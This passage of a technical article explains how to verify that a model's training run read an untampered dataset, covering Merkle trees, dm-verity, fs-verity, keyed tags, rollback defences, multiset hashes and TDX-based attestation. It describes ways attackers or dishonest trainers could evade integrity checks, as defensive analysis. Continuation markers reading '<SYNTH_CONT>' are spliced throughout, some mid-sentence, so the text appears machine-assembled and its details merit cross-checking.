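| Blocks 0 to 7 | 12, 45, 33, 80, 27, 64, 51, 9 |

The first pair, for example, gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, so its value is 51.

The team keeps the root, 91, somewhere safe and leaves the rest of the tree on the disk with the data. To check block 5, the program reads the block and three stored values: 27 for block 4, 16 for blocks 6 and 7, and 66 for blocks 0 to 3. It then works its way up:

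1. Hash block 5, which gives 64.
2. Combine 27 and 64. The sum is 529, so the value is 29.
3. Combine 29 and 16. The sum is 199, so the value is 99.
4. Combine 66 and 99. The sum is 891, so the value is 91, which matches the root.

If someone has changed the block so that its hash is 65, the same steps give 36, 20 and 38, and the program rejects the block.

The three stored values come from the same disk as the data, so an attacker can change them too. Under the toy rule, replacing the stored 27 with 58 makes the altered block pass, because 3 × 58 + 7 × 65 = 629 also ends in 29. With SHA-256, finding such a replacement is practically impossible, so the tree can safely stay on an untrusted disk and only the root needs protection.

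### Scaling up to a terabyte

A tree that hashes blocks in pairs needs one more level each time the number of blocks doubles. A terabyte contains about 244 million blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes), so it would need 28 levels. Linux uses a wider tree. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so 128 of them fit in a 4 KiB block, and Linux hashes them 128 at a time. For the same terabyte, the bottom level takes 1,907,349 hash blocks, the next 14,902, the third 117 and the top level one. These four levels add up to about 7.9 gigabytes, less than 1% of the data.

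Checking a data block from scratch takes five hashes, one for the block and one for each level. The machine can usually stop earlier because it keeps already verified hash blocks in memory. The top three levels take up only about 62 megabytes.

Shuffled training makes less use of this shortcut than reading from beginning to end. In the 800-gigabyte dataset from before, each record of 8,192 two-byte tokens fills four blocks. If the bottom-level hash block for a record isn't in memory, the machine has to fetch it as a fifth block. In the worst case, this adds 200 gigabytes of reading per epoch. But each of these hash blocks covers 32 records, so the loader needs it 32 times per epoch, and the operating system is much more likely to keep it in memory than any one record. The whole tree is 6.3 gigabytes, so a large machine may well keep all of it there.

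A Merkle tree adds much more overhead to writing data than to reading it. Burke, Sheatsley and colleagues tested a binary tree on fast cloud disks under a workload of 99% writes in *On Scalable Integrity Checking for Secure Cloud Disks* (2024). Throughput fell by nearly 60% on a 16-megabyte disk and by 75% on a 4-terabyte one, because every write changes all the hashes between the block and the root. Workloads that mostly read data were not a problem, because the hashes they needed were in memory more than 99% of the time.

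That last figure may be optimistic for training, because the tests used workloads that read some blocks far more often than others, whereas a training run reads all blocks equally often. For the same reason, training would gain little from the tree that Burke and colleagues propose, which gives frequently read blocks shorter paths to the root and is up to 2.2 times as fast.

A team that checks whole records may not need a tree. A list with one hash per record would take about 1.6 gigabytes for this dataset. The loader could copy the list into protected memory, check it once against a reference value, then compare each record with its entry. A tree is more useful when memory is limited, or when the operating system does the checking without information about where records begin.

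### How Linux checks each read

Linux has two tools of this kind. The first, dm-verity, protects a whole read-only disk or disk image. The team copies the dataset to the disk, runs a program that builds the tree, and supplies the root hash when it attaches the disk to the training machine. Linux then checks each block when loading it into the page cache. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, the root hash has to be trustworthy because "there is no other authenticity beyond this point".

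If the hashes don't match the root, the read fails, and the training program gets an error instead of the replaced document. The tool avoids the double fetch because Linux checks a page before any program can read it, and the program then reads that same page. A record also can't mix old and new text from the disk, because every page must match the same root.

Some settings weaken this. With `ignore_corruption`, Linux only logs a bad block and delivers it anyway. A dishonest trainer could use this setting and still truthfully report the right root hash, so a verifier needs evidence of the settings too. (Other settings restart or halt the machine when it finds a bad block.)

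The second tool, fs-verity, works on single files. When a team turns it on for a file, Linux builds the tree, makes the contents read-only and checks every page it loads from disk, including pages of memory-mapped files. A memory-mapped loader that touches an altered page receives an error signal that normally ends the program. A program can also request the file's digest, a hash that identifies its contents. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page explains that this takes the same short time for a file of any size, because Linux doesn't read the file. Linux only guarantees that later reads of data that doesn't match the digest will fail.

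The digest is a hash of the root hash, the file's size and a few other details. The size is included because a large file has the same root hash as a small file containing only the top block of the large file's tree.

Even though the contents are read-only, someone can still delete the file and put another fs-verity file in its place. The training program therefore has to compare the digest with a reference value, and it should do this on the file it has already opened. If it checks the digest and then opens the path again, an attacker can swap the files in between, as in Bishop and Dilger's example with /tmp/X.

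For a dataset in the Megatron format, the token file, its index and the saved reading order would each need their own digest. With dm-verity, the team can put all three on one disk image covered by one root hash.

Debian's *fsverity.rst* lists ext4, f2fs and btrfs as the file systems that support fs-verity. These are for local disks, but large training clusters often read from storage over a network. Turning on fs-verity at the storage server doesn't protect against a server that deliberately sends altered data. Linux lets a server send the tree with the file so that the training machine can check the data itself, but the training machine needs extra software to do this.

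### Checking only the first read

dm-verity's overhead can matter on slower machines, so it has an option, `check_at_most_once`, that makes Linux verify each data block only on the first read from disk. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this detects only offline tampering (changes made while the disk isn't in use) and misses changes made while the system is running.

This reopens the gap for training. In the earlier example with three epochs and 512 gigabytes of memory, the machine would verify all 800 gigabytes during the first epoch. It would then read about 582 gigabytes from disk in each of the other two epochs without checking them. An attacker who waited until the second epoch to replace a record would get past the check.

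Even a single-epoch run isn't necessarily safe. If the team scans the attached disk for toxic text before training, the scan counts as the first read of every block, so Linux won't verify the blocks again when the training program reads them.

### Pages that are already in memory

Even without that option, neither tool checks a page again while it stays in the page cache. If the operating system drops the page, the next read comes from the disk and Linux verifies it again. Skipping checks on cached pages saves a lot of hashing, and it is safe as long as nobody can change the cached copy.

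Several Linux flaws have let people change the copy of a file cached in memory. Ubuntu's *DirtyPipe* (2022) describes one that allowed overwriting readable files in the page cache, including files on read-only file systems. Rapid7 describes a similar flaw from 2026, CVE-2026-31431, that let an ordinary user write four bytes into the cached copy of any file they could read. In a token file, four bytes are two tokens. The file on disk stays the same, so hashing the disk's contents wouldn't reveal the change.

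In June 2026, *На диске всё чисто, а root уже взяли* (Antipov, 2026) reported another flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-46331, and noted that integrity checks may find nothing because the change exists only in memory. The attacks described for the two 2026 flaws alter programs to gain administrator rights, and neither report mentions training data. An attacker would need an account on the training machine, so a protected virtual machine that runs only the training software is much less exposed. A loader that copies each record into private memory and hashes the copy would catch such a change, but it would have to hash cached records too.

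### Federated learning from a verified disk

*EXCLAVEFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) uses dm-verity for training data in federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train a model together. Each trains on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model, so the others can't see whether it used the dataset it promised.

With ExclaveFL, each organisation puts its dataset on a disk image with a Merkle tree. The training software runs in what the paper calls an exclave, an isolated environment that protects its contents from changes but doesn't depend on keeping them secret. Linux checks blocks against the tree as the software reads them. The exclave then produces a signed record containing the root hash, hashes of the model before and after training, and a measurement of the software.

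If an organisation edits the image while the software is reading it, the check fails. If the organisation switches to a different image between training rounds, the next signed record contains a different root hash, which an auditor who compares the records will notice. The organisation can also mix a random value into the tree to keep outsiders from identifying a private dataset by hashing likely candidates.

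In tests with four organisations, ExclaveFL reduced training throughput by less than 12% compared with ordinary virtual machines. Checking the data caused little of this slowdown. The total time to train GPT-2, a small language model, rose from 10,721 to 11,897 seconds, but the training step, which includes reading the dataset, rose only from 8,387 to 8,659 seconds, or about 3%. Coordinating the separate exclaves and moving data between them took more than half of the extra time. A simpler setup that also used protected virtual machines and dm-verity was about 4% slower than the unprotected one.

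The disk itself slowed down much more. Reading sequentially from a protected disk was 62% slower than from an ordinary one, and each read took 2.7 times as long. These figures include the slowdown from the protected virtual machine, which the test didn't measure separately. If the ordinary disk reached its limit of 200 megabytes per second, the protected one read at about 76. Reading 800 gigabytes would then take almost three hours instead of just over one. That hardly matters when an epoch lasts four days, but it could leave GPUs idle in a faster run.

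The training results probably underestimate the overhead for a large dataset. The largest text collection tested had just over 100 million tokens, split across four machines with 320 gigabytes of memory each. After the first pass, the page cache could have supplied nearly all of the data, so these runs show little about a loader that keeps reading from disk.

The prototype is also slightly less secure than the design because Guo and colleagues used a software component to sign the records. A true exclave needs changes to AMD's processor firmware, which only AMD can make.

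### Finding out what changed

When a check fails, dm-verity can log which 4 KiB block was wrong. For a token file, the team can use the index to find the document that block belongs to. For a table, the team may want to know which row or column changed.

*Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) describes a program that hashes each cell of a table separately. Each hash covers the column's name, the row number and the value. If row 3 of the column "amount" contains 42, the program hashes the text "col:amount:3:42". It builds a separate tree for each column, then combines the columns' root hashes into a single root for the table.

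The root alone doesn't show where a change is. To find it, the verifier needs an authentic copy of the table, which it can confirm by checking that the copy's root matches the reference value. It then builds a tree for each version of the table and compares the two. In the paper's example, the check fails after someone has already trained a model on a partner's dataset. If only the labels in rows 412 and 890 changed, a little retraining may be enough, but thousands of altered labels would call for a full investigation.

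In the tests, the method correctly identified every changed cell, while a tree with one hash per row could identify only the row. For tables with 50 rows, building the tree took 4 times as long as building a row-based tree when the table had 3 columns, and 30 times as long when it had 30. A table with 800 rows and 10 columns took about a second, so at the same rate a million rows would take around 20 minutes.

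Inserting a row makes every later row show up as changed, because each one gets a new number. All the test files were under 2 megabytes. Ali and Cassioli concede that a signed list of separate hashes would locate a single change just as well. The method is best suited to investigating a failed check, since a loader would have to follow 30 paths through the tree to verify one row of a 30-column table.

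### A keyed code for each record

Instead of building a tree, a team can store a keyed code with each record, like the tags in authenticated encryption:

tagᵢ = MAC(K, dᵢ),

where K is the secret key and dᵢ is record i. The loader computes the tag again at every read and needs no other hashes, however large the dataset is. In measurements by Burke and colleagues, encrypting a 4 KB block and computing its tag took about 2 microseconds. At that speed, one processor core could handle 800 gigabytes in about six and a half minutes.

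The weakness, as in the earlier example with records A to E, is that an attacker can copy B and its tag over C, or restore the old record C₀ with its tag. To prevent both, the tag has to cover the record's position i and the dataset's version v as well:

tagᵢ = MAC(K, v ‖ i ‖ dᵢ).

| What the tag covers | X in place of C | B copied over C | C₀ restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
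| Position and record | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Version, position and record | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

When checking a tag, the loader has to use the position it asked for and the version it expects, not values stored beside the record, because an attacker could copy those too. The version and position numbers also need a fixed length. Otherwise, the tagged data would begin with 112 for both version 1, position 12 and version 11, position 2, and a tag for one could be valid for the other.

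If the team uses the same key for several datasets, the tag should also cover the dataset's name. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-integrity* page describes a similar precaution in a Linux tool that stores a tag for each small section of a disk. One option mixes a random value specific to the disk into the authentication codes, so that an attacker can't move data from one disk to another. But dm-integrity checks each section separately and has no root hash, so it can't detect when someone restores an old section together with its old tag.

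If every tag includes the dataset's version, the team has to compute new tags for the whole dataset whenever the publisher corrects a single record. With a Merkle tree, the team only has to update the hashes on the path from that record to the root. The new root identifies the new version, and the old record no longer matches it.

In either case, the loader has to get the root hash or the current version number from a place the attacker can't change. *Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity* (2018) similarly notes that disk encryption needs additional information in external trusted storage to detect old data.

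A tag is also poor evidence for an outsider, because anyone who has the key can compute a valid tag for X. A dishonest trainer with the key could replace C and satisfy every check. A root hash has no secret, so a regulator can compute it from the approved dataset and compare. (Neither a tag nor a tree keeps track of which records the loader has read. A multiset hash, which accumulates items in any order, is better suited to that.)

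### Encrypted datasets in practice

*Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2025) describes Citadel++, a system that lets the owners of several datasets train someone else's model without revealing their data. The owners encrypt their datasets and upload them to untrusted storage. A separate key service, running in a trusted execution environment, holds the decryption keys. It releases them to a training component only after attestation confirms that the component runs the expected software with the agreed settings. The key service then discards its own copies.

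The storage provider can't read the data without the keys, but it may be able to swap two genuine records undetected, depending on how the owners encrypt them. If they encrypt the dataset as one authenticated file, any rearrangement will make decryption fail. If they encrypt each record separately, each record's authentication tag must also cover its position to reveal a swap.

Owners can choose their own keys in Citadel++, so they can prevent rollback simply by using a new key for each version of the dataset. An older version then won't decrypt with the current key. Citadel++ uses dm-verity too, but to protect the software that processes the data.

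### Rollback after a crash

If someone restores old data during a run, a machine that keeps the current hashes in protected memory will detect it. After a restart, that memory is empty. If the machine then loads its hashes from the same disk as the data, an attacker can restore old versions of both, and they will match.

*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) calls the first case an online rollback and the second an offline rollback. An attacker who controls the host can cause an offline rollback at any time by crashing the protected virtual machine. This looks like an ordinary crash to the restarted program.

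Rollbaccine prevents this by keeping copies on other machines. Whenever a program writes to the disk, the system encrypts the data, stores its hash in protected memory and sends a copy to at least one backup machine, which also runs in a trusted execution environment. At each read, the system compares the data's hash with the one in memory. If they don't match, it deliberately crashes the machine and repairs the disk from a backup. After any crash, it gets the current hashes from the most up-to-date backup before it uses the disk again.

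The hashes took up 2.4 gigabytes of memory in the tests. Moving the lowest two levels of the hash tree to the disk reduced this to 9.6 megabytes, but the system then had to read more from the disk. Rollbaccine added no more than 19% overhead in most tests, which included a database and a web server. A simulated mail server, which constantly waits for its writes to reach permanent storage, lost 71% of its throughput.

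Most of that work is unnecessary for a training dataset, because nobody should be writing to it. Its root hash never changes, so a restarted machine only has to get the same 32 bytes from a trusted place, such as settings that the hardware measures at startup. (If an attacker can replace the root hash as well, the check will accept whatever dataset they choose.)

Checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during the run, are harder to protect because they keep changing. Suppose an attacker crashes the machine on day 6 and restores the checkpoint from day 3, along with its hash and the loader's saved position. The run will continue from day 3, and every record it reads will pass the dataset's check. If the attacker does this repeatedly, the run may never finish. To detect the attack, the machine needs a reliable record of which checkpoint is the latest, and that record must survive a crash.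 Rollbaccine's backups provide one.

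## How can one short value record everything that was read?

A Merkle tree can't show that a run covered the whole dataset, so the program also needs a record of everything it reads. A full list would be long, because three epochs over the 800-gigabyte dataset from earlier take about 146 million reads. A signed statement holds only short values, so the program has to condense the list as it reads.

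The obvious way to do this is a hash chain. The program starts with a fixed value c₀, and after reading its k-th record, dₖ, it computes

cₖ = H(cₖ₋₁ ‖ dₖ).

The last value in the chain depends on every record and on the order in which the records were read. With the toy rule from the Merkle tree example (the last two digits of 3a + 7b), the record hashes 12, 7 and 30 give 65 in that order and 1 in the reverse order. Training programs shuffle their records, so a chain gives a different result on every run, and nobody can publish one reference value. A verifier who knew the random seed behind the shuffle could work out the order, but would have to hash the whole dataset again for each run. If several loader processes work in parallel, the seed may not determine the order in which records arrive.

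### A hash that ignores order

*Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking* (Clarke, Devadas and colleagues, 2003) introduced a kind of hash that avoids this problem. A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't matter but repeats count, so {A, B, B} equals {B, A, B} but not {A, B}. A multiset hash turns a multiset of any size into a fixed-length value. It is also incremental, meaning a program can add an item using only the current value and the new item.

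The simplest version to explain multiplies. Let h(b) be the hash of a single item b, and let M_b be the number of times b occurs in the multiset M. Then

H(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b),

where the program does the multiplication in a finite field. The most familiar finite field is the whole numbers modulo a prime p: after each multiplication, the program divides by p and keeps the remainder.

Take p = 101 and three records, A, B and C, with hashes 7, 12 and 30. The program starts at 1 and multiplies by each record's hash as it reads the record. For the order A, B, C, it gets 7, then 84, then 84 × 30 = 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96. Since multiplication gives the same result in any order, so does every shuffle. Now suppose someone replaces B with a record whose hash is 13:

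| What the loader reads | Total |
|---|---|
| A, B and C, in any order | 96 |
| A, the replacement and C | 3 |
| Two clean epochs | 25 |
| One tampered epoch and one clean one | 86 |

The total for two clean epochs is 96 × 96 modulo 101. In general, if E is the expected total for one epoch, the expected total for e epochs is Eᵉ. A verifier can compute this without knowing how the program shuffled the records.

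Several machines can also share the work. If one machine reads A and C, its total is 7 × 30 = 210, which leaves a remainder of 8. Another reads B and gets 12. Multiplying their totals gives 96 again. A hash chain can't be split this way, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

### Why collisions are hard to find

An attacker can easily defeat the toy version. Replacing B and C with records whose hashes are 3 and 19 gives a product of 7 × 3 × 19 = 399, which also leaves a remainder of 96. A collision is two different multisets with the same hash, and a multiset hash is collision-resistant if nobody can find a collision with a realistic amount of computation. Modulo 101, even a random change goes unnoticed about one time in a hundred. Real systems use a far larger prime. Chantasantitam and colleagues, for example, chose a 2,048-bit prime, so their multiset hash is 256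 bytes long for a dataset of any size.

A large prime makes a lucky guess very unlikely, but an attacker might still find a clever method. Clarke and colleagues showed that any such method would also solve the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers have studied for decades. In the toy field, every number from 1 to 100 is a power of 2, and its discrete logarithm is the exponent. For instance, 2⁷¹ leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 101, so the discrete logarithm of 12 is 71. Anyone can find the exponent for a small prime by trying all the powers, but nobody knows a practical way to find it on ordinary computers for a suitable prime of 2,048 bits. A large quantum computer could do it.

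The collision above shows how the proof works. Suppose someone wants to know the discrete logarithm of 12, call it x, and has a program that finds collisions. They give the program four hash values: 12, and three that they made themselves by choosing powers of 2:

30 = 2⁹⁴, 3 = 2⁶⁹ and 19 = 2⁹⁶.

The program reports the collision 12 × 30 = 3 × 19. Writing each number as a power of 2 gives x + 94 = 69 + 96 modulo 100, so x = 71. The exponents are compared modulo 100 because 2¹⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, after which the powers repeat. In the real proof, the person also disguises 12 by multiplying it by a random power of 2, so that the program can't treat it differently from the other numbers. If the program returns a collision that doesn't involve the disguised number, the person tries again.

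The proof assumes that h behaves like a random function whose outputs are spread over the whole field. Clarke and colleagues suggested MD5 or SHA-1 for h in 2003, but researchers have since found collisions in both, and two records with the same h would be interchangeable. SHA-256 is a better choice, but its output is only 256 bits long. To match the proof, an implementation with a 2,048-bit prime should stretch that output, for example by hashing each record's hash again with several different counters and joining the results.

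### Faster ways to combine the hashes

Multiplying numbers this large is slow, so the 2003 paper also offers three versions that avoid it.

| Version | Secret key | Handles repeated items | Speed | Length of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | Needed | No | Fast | Short |
| Addition | Needed | Yes | Fast | Short |
| Vector addition | Not needed | Yes | Medium | Long |
| Multiplication | Not needed | Yes | Slow | Short |

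XOR compares two binary numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. For the toy hashes 7, 12 and 30, the result is 21. But any number XORed with itself gives zero, so after two epochs the total is zero whatever the dataset contains. If an attacker replaces B before the first epoch and leaves the replacement there, the total doesn't change. The XOR version also stores the number of items, but that is six with or without the replacement.

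This version is only set-collision resistant, which means it's hard to find a collision if at least one of the two collections has no repeats. A team can still use it by starting a new total for each epoch, because a clean epoch contains each record once.

The additive version adds the hashes modulo a large power of two, so repeats accumulate instead of cancelling. It needs a secret key because sums are easier to manipulate than products. If the hash function were public, an attacker could search for records whose hashes add up to the right total, and Clarke and colleagues left open whether that search is hard enough to rely on. The vector version adds lists of numbers instead of single numbers. This makes the search as hard as a well-known problem about finding short vectors in lattices, but the total is much longer.

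The keyed versions need further protection if an attacker can see the totals. If each total is a plain XOR of 256-bit keyed hashes, an attacker who has seen the totals of about 512 known collections can probably construct a collision with linear algebra. Clarke and colleagues prevent this by mixing a fresh random value into each total.

The best version depends on who has to be convinced. A team that only wants to catch a dishonest storage provider can keep a key inside the training program and use addition. Multiplication or vector addition is better for convincing a regulator, for the same reason that a root hash is better evidence than a keyed tag.

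### Why each record needs its position

With the hashes defined so far, two records can be swapped without detection. If the loader requests record 2 and gets C, then requests record 3 and gets B, it multiplies the same three hashes and still gets 96. In *Offline Integrity Checking of Untrusted Storage*, Clarke, Gassend and colleagues note the same weakness in two older hash functions for messages divided into blocks. Without the block numbers, rearranging the blocks doesn't change the hash.

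Such a swap can give two images each other's labels. Storage that can return any genuine record for any request can also control the order in which the model trains on the data, as long as it delivers each record once. The reordering attacks by Shumailov and colleagues needed only this control over order.

As with keyed tags, the remedy is to include each record's position, so each item in the multiset is i ‖ dᵢ instead of dᵢ. Suppose 7, 12 and 30 are now the hashes of "1, A", "2, B" and "3, C". After B and C swap places, the program hashes "2, C" and "3, B" instead. If these hash to 45 and 62, the product is 7 × 45 × 62 = 19,530, which leaves a remainder of 37 instead of 96.

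Chantasantitam and colleagues prove that this works for any dataset. The expected multiset contains exactly one item for each position. If the storage supplies a wrong record for position i, the program adds an item that isn't in the expected multiset, so the two multisets differ. If their totals still match, the two multisets are a hash collision, which means an attacker who could reliably cheat could also break the hash.

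Positions also distinguish duplicates. Web text often contains the same passage several times, but "4, passage" and "900, passage" are different items, so a clean epoch has no repeated items even if the dataset has repeated passages.

The total still doesn't show the order in which the program requested the positions. If the loader shuffles them itself in protected memory, the storage can't change that order. But an order saved to disk, as in Megatron Core, needs its own hash, because rearranging it leaves the total at 96.

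### Checking a memory afterwards

Multiset hashes grew out of the more general problem of how a program with a small trusted memory can use a large untrusted one. Blum and four colleagues posed this problem in 1991, according to *How Efficient can Memory Checking be?* by Dwork, Naor and colleagues. Blum's group distinguished between online and offline checkers. An online checker verifies each answer from the untrusted memory before the program uses it, as a Merkle tree does. An offline checker lets the program carry on and reports whether any answer was wrong only after a series of operations.

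Blum's offline checker could detect random faults. Clarke's group at MIT extended it to withstand an attacker who controls the memory. Their checker keeps two multiset hashes, one for everything it has written and one for everything it has read. It reads the old value at an address before writing a new one, and writes a value back after each read. At the end, it reads every address once more. If the memory has worked correctly, the checker will have read each value exactly as often as it wrote it, and the two hashes will match.

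However, two plain logs aren't quite enough. Suppose an address contains 5 and the program is about to store 8 there. The checker first reads the old value, but the compromised memory returns 8, which the program hasn't written yet. The checker then writes 8. At the next read, the memory returns the outdated 5. Both logs now contain one 5 and one 8, so they match even though both reads returned the wrong value.

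To prevent this, the checker attaches a time stamp to each value it writes and makes every new stamp larger than any it has read. No later write can then have the same stamp as the 8 that the memory supplied too early, so the logs will differ.

Training data is a much easier case. Nobody should write to it during the run, so the write log is known in advance and contains each record once per epoch. The loader only has to keep the read hash and compare it with the expected total. It doesn't need time stamps or write-backs, and it doesn't need an extra pass at the end because every epoch already reads the whole dataset.

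Jolt, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, also uses offline checking, according to a16z crypto's *Offline Memory Checking*. Three parts of Jolt use it, and two of them need only memory that never changes. Those two look up the program's code and the results of its instructions.

### What the two kinds of checking cost

An online checker with a tree has to fetch extra hashes for each access, and the number of hashes grows with the logarithm of the memory's size. The offline checker adds the same small amount of work to each access, however large the memory is, but it has to go through all the addresses whenever it compares the logs.

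Clarke, Suh and colleagues combined the two in *Towards Constant Bandwidth Overhead Integrity Checking of Untrusted Data*. Their checker keeps data in a tree at first and moves it to the logs when this seems likely to save traffic. In a simulation with a small cache, they varied the number of memory operations between checks. With checks every 1,000 operations or fewer, the combined checker stayed with the tree and had the same overhead. At about 10,000 operations, it added 21.4 bytes of traffic per operation, compared with 21.0 for the tree alone. At ten million, it added only 1.6 bytes, 92.4% less than the tree. They left the logs alone out of the comparison because their overhead is so high when checks are frequent.

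These artificial workloads used only about 16 kilobytes of data, so the percentages are weak evidence about a training cluster. The reasoning behind the design applies better to training. Clarke and colleagues observe that a program often performs millions of operations before it reaches a critical operation, their term for one that matters to the outside world, such as signing a result. The checker has to finish its comparison before the critical operation. In training, that operation is releasing the model or signing a statement about it, which may come weeks after the first read.

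Could a better design make online checking as cheap as offline checking? For memory that a program also writes to, the answer is no. Dwork and colleagues proved a lower bound for checkers that always look in the same predetermined places for a given address. If the memory has n entries and the checker's trusted memory is much smaller (at most n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε above zero), some operations must involve a number of queries at least proportional to

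log n / log log n.

This covered the designs known at the time, but left open whether a checker could do better by choosing places at random or by deciding where to look next from what it had just read. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa (2024), in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, ruled that out too. They showed that a checker with p bits of trusted memory and q queries per operation must satisfy

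p ≥ n / (log n)^(O(q)),

where O(q) means at most a constant times q. With few queries, the trusted memory has to be nearly as large as the data itself.

Neither result implies a high overhead for checking a fixed dataset. Dwork and colleagues trace the logarithmic overhead to the need to detect rollback, and a dataset that never changes has no older versions to roll back to except previous releases. Boyle and colleagues also show that reads can take few queries if writes take many: a checker that makes only a constant number of queries per read must make at least some fixed power of n queries per write. The keyed tags described earlier fit this pattern. They require little work per read and much more per correction, which suits a dataset that changes once a year.

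These lower bounds do not apply to offline checkers. Offline checkers used to be inefficient for short runs, because Blum's checker had to scan the whole memory even after a few operations. Checking 1,000 reads from a dataset of 49 million records would have required about 49,000 extra reads for each read checked. Dwork and colleagues designed an offline checker whose average overhead per operation stays constant even for short runs.

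### Finding out late

A tree allows a bad record to be stopped before the model trains on it, whereas with a multiset hash the team finds out only afterward, when it compares the totals. If an epoch takes four days and the loader reads a bad record on the first morning, the team loses almost four days of training.

Comparing totals after every epoch saves time and can catch errors that a single comparison at the end would miss. Suppose a faulty loader reads A, A and C in the first epoch and B, B and C in the second. The totals for the two epochs are 56 and 78, and neither matches the correct total of 96. But 56 × 78 leaves a remainder of 25, the correct total for two clean epochs, because the loader read each record twice over the whole run.

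For language models that train on most of their data only once, the epoch ends when the run does. If the team fixes the reading order in advance, it can compare totals more often by dividing the run into, say, 100 segments. When it first hashes the dataset, it looks up the segment in which the loader will read each record and multiplies the record's hash into that segment's expected total. This takes one pass and produces 100 totals of 256 bytes each. In a ten-day run, the program can compare totals about every two and a half hours.

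If the order isn't known beforehand, the team can divide the dataset into sections, shuffle the records within each section and train on one section at a time. Each section's expected total is the same whatever order its records are read in. The shuffle is less thorough, though, because records from different sections never appear in the same batch.

A mismatch doesn't show which record was wrong. Clarke's group considered this acceptable for certified execution, in which a processor signs a statement that it ran a program correctly, because a failed check only means that no certificate is issued. A regulator may also find this acceptable for a training run. The training team will probably want to find the altered record, and smaller segments narrow the search.

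Late detection is also a security risk, because the program processes unverified bytes. If a crafted image exploits a flaw in the image decoder, the attacker may gain control of the training program before the comparison and could then write the expected total into memory. With a tree, the program rejects the image before decoding it.

A team can also use a tree to verify each record and separately track which positions the loader has read. Within an epoch, this tracking takes one bit per record, or about 6 megabytes for 49 million records. The combination catches both false and skipped records without slow multiplications. With the multiset hash, however, the loader needs no stored hashes or reference value during the run, and a verifier can decide later which dataset to compare the result with.

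### Loaders that repeat or drop records

The expected total is easy to compute in advance if the loader reads every position once per epoch, but many loaders skip or repeat a few records. If eight machines share 1,000,003 records, for example, the loader has to drop three or repeat five to give each machine the same number. Shuffling changes which records these are in each epoch, so the total won't match the expected one even if nobody has tampered with the data.

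The verifier can correct for this if it knows which records the loader dropped or repeated. For a dropped record, it divides by that record's hash, which is possible in a finite field. If the loader dropped C, the verifier divides 96 by 30 and gets 84 (since 84 × 30 leaves a remainder of 96), which is the total for A and B alone. For a repeated record, it multiplies by that record's hash once more.

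The loader can also read and hash the leftover records without training on them. The total then matches but no longer describes exactly what the model trained on. Leaving out three records in a million hardly matters if the loader drops them at random, but a dishonest trainer who can choose them could leave out the same three in every epoch.

Some loaders depart much further from one read per record. Developers often make a model see high-quality text several times and sample only part of the rest. If cᵢ is the number of times the loader read position i, the total should be

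∏ h(i ‖ dᵢ)^(cᵢ).

Reading A once, B twice and C never gives 7 × 12 × 12 = 1,008, which leaves 99. To check the total, the verifier needs all the counts, plus either the dataset or a trustworthy list of its record hashes. It can recompute the counts if the sampler is an ordinary program with a known seed. Otherwise the training program has to report them, which takes perhaps one byte per record, or 49 megabytes for this dataset.

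A matching total confirms that the reported counts are correct, but the verifier still has to decide whether they are acceptable. A trainer who left out C can truthfully report a count of zero for it, and the total will match.

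## Does measuring every record work for language models, and at what cost?

Measuring every record works in tests on a single machine. PAL\*M, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, accumulates a multiset hash while a language model trains on data from an untrusted disk. This added about 6% to the training time of a small model and roughly 1% to 2% to the fine-tuning time of larger ones. It added far more to tasks that do little computation on each record. Nobody seems to have tried it on a large pretraining run, which would need many machines.

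### What the attacker controls

PAL\*M runs inside a trust domain, Intel's name for a virtual machine protected by its TDX technology, and uses an NVIDIA H100 GPU that can join the protected environment. Chantasantitam and colleagues trust the processor, the GPU hardware and the TDX module, Intel's software for isolating trust domains. They assume an attacker controls the rest of the host, including the disk and the hypervisor (the program that creates and manages virtual machines), and can read, change or replay any network message.

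Because the hypervisor creates the trust domain, the attacker can start one with altered software, such as a loader that misreports what it read. PAL\*M can't prevent this, but the TDX module hashes the software image before starting it, and the hash appears in the signed statement. The attacker could also attach an unprotected GPU. The statement would then lack the token that a genuine H100 supplies about its configuration, and the verifier would reject it.

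The security model leaves out side-channel attacks, which can recover a secret key from signals such as differences in timing or power use. This omission is significant because someone with the signing key could forge any statement. Chantasantitam and colleagues acknowledge these attacks and treat defending against them as a separate problem.

### From a record to a signed statement

Suppose the team from the Monday example wants to show a regulator which dataset its model learned from. With PAL\*M, this takes six steps:

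1. The team sends a request that names the operation, the inputs and a challenge. The host saves the inputs to its disk.
2. The program in the trust domain reads the dataset. If everything fits in memory, it loads the dataset and hashes it once. Otherwise it maps the file, hashes each record together with its position when the loader samples it, and multiplies the result into a running total.
3. The GPU trains the model. It exchanges data with the trust domain over a channel whose keys the two agreed on at startup.
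4. The program hashes the finished model. It puts the operation, the challenge and all the measurements into a field that the hardware will include in its report.
5. The processor creates the report, which also contains the hash of the trust domain's software, and attaches a message authentication code.
6. The report passes through the untrusted host to Intel's quoting enclave, a small protected program. The enclave checks the code and signs the contents. Intel calls the result a quote.

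For a training run, the quote covers the dataset, the training settings, the model's architecture, the tokeniser and the trained model. The regulator doesn't need to see the dataset or the model. It checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the software and GPU measurements with reference values from Intel and NVIDIA, and finally compares the dataset's measurement with a value from an authority it trusts.

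The regulator also doesn't have to be online during the run. An offline regulator can't send a fresh random number, so Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest deriving the challenge from a timestamp.

If the host replaces a document on day 3, the program reads the replacement and multiplies its hash into the total. The run continues normally and ends with a valid signature on the wrong total, so the regulator rejects the quote.

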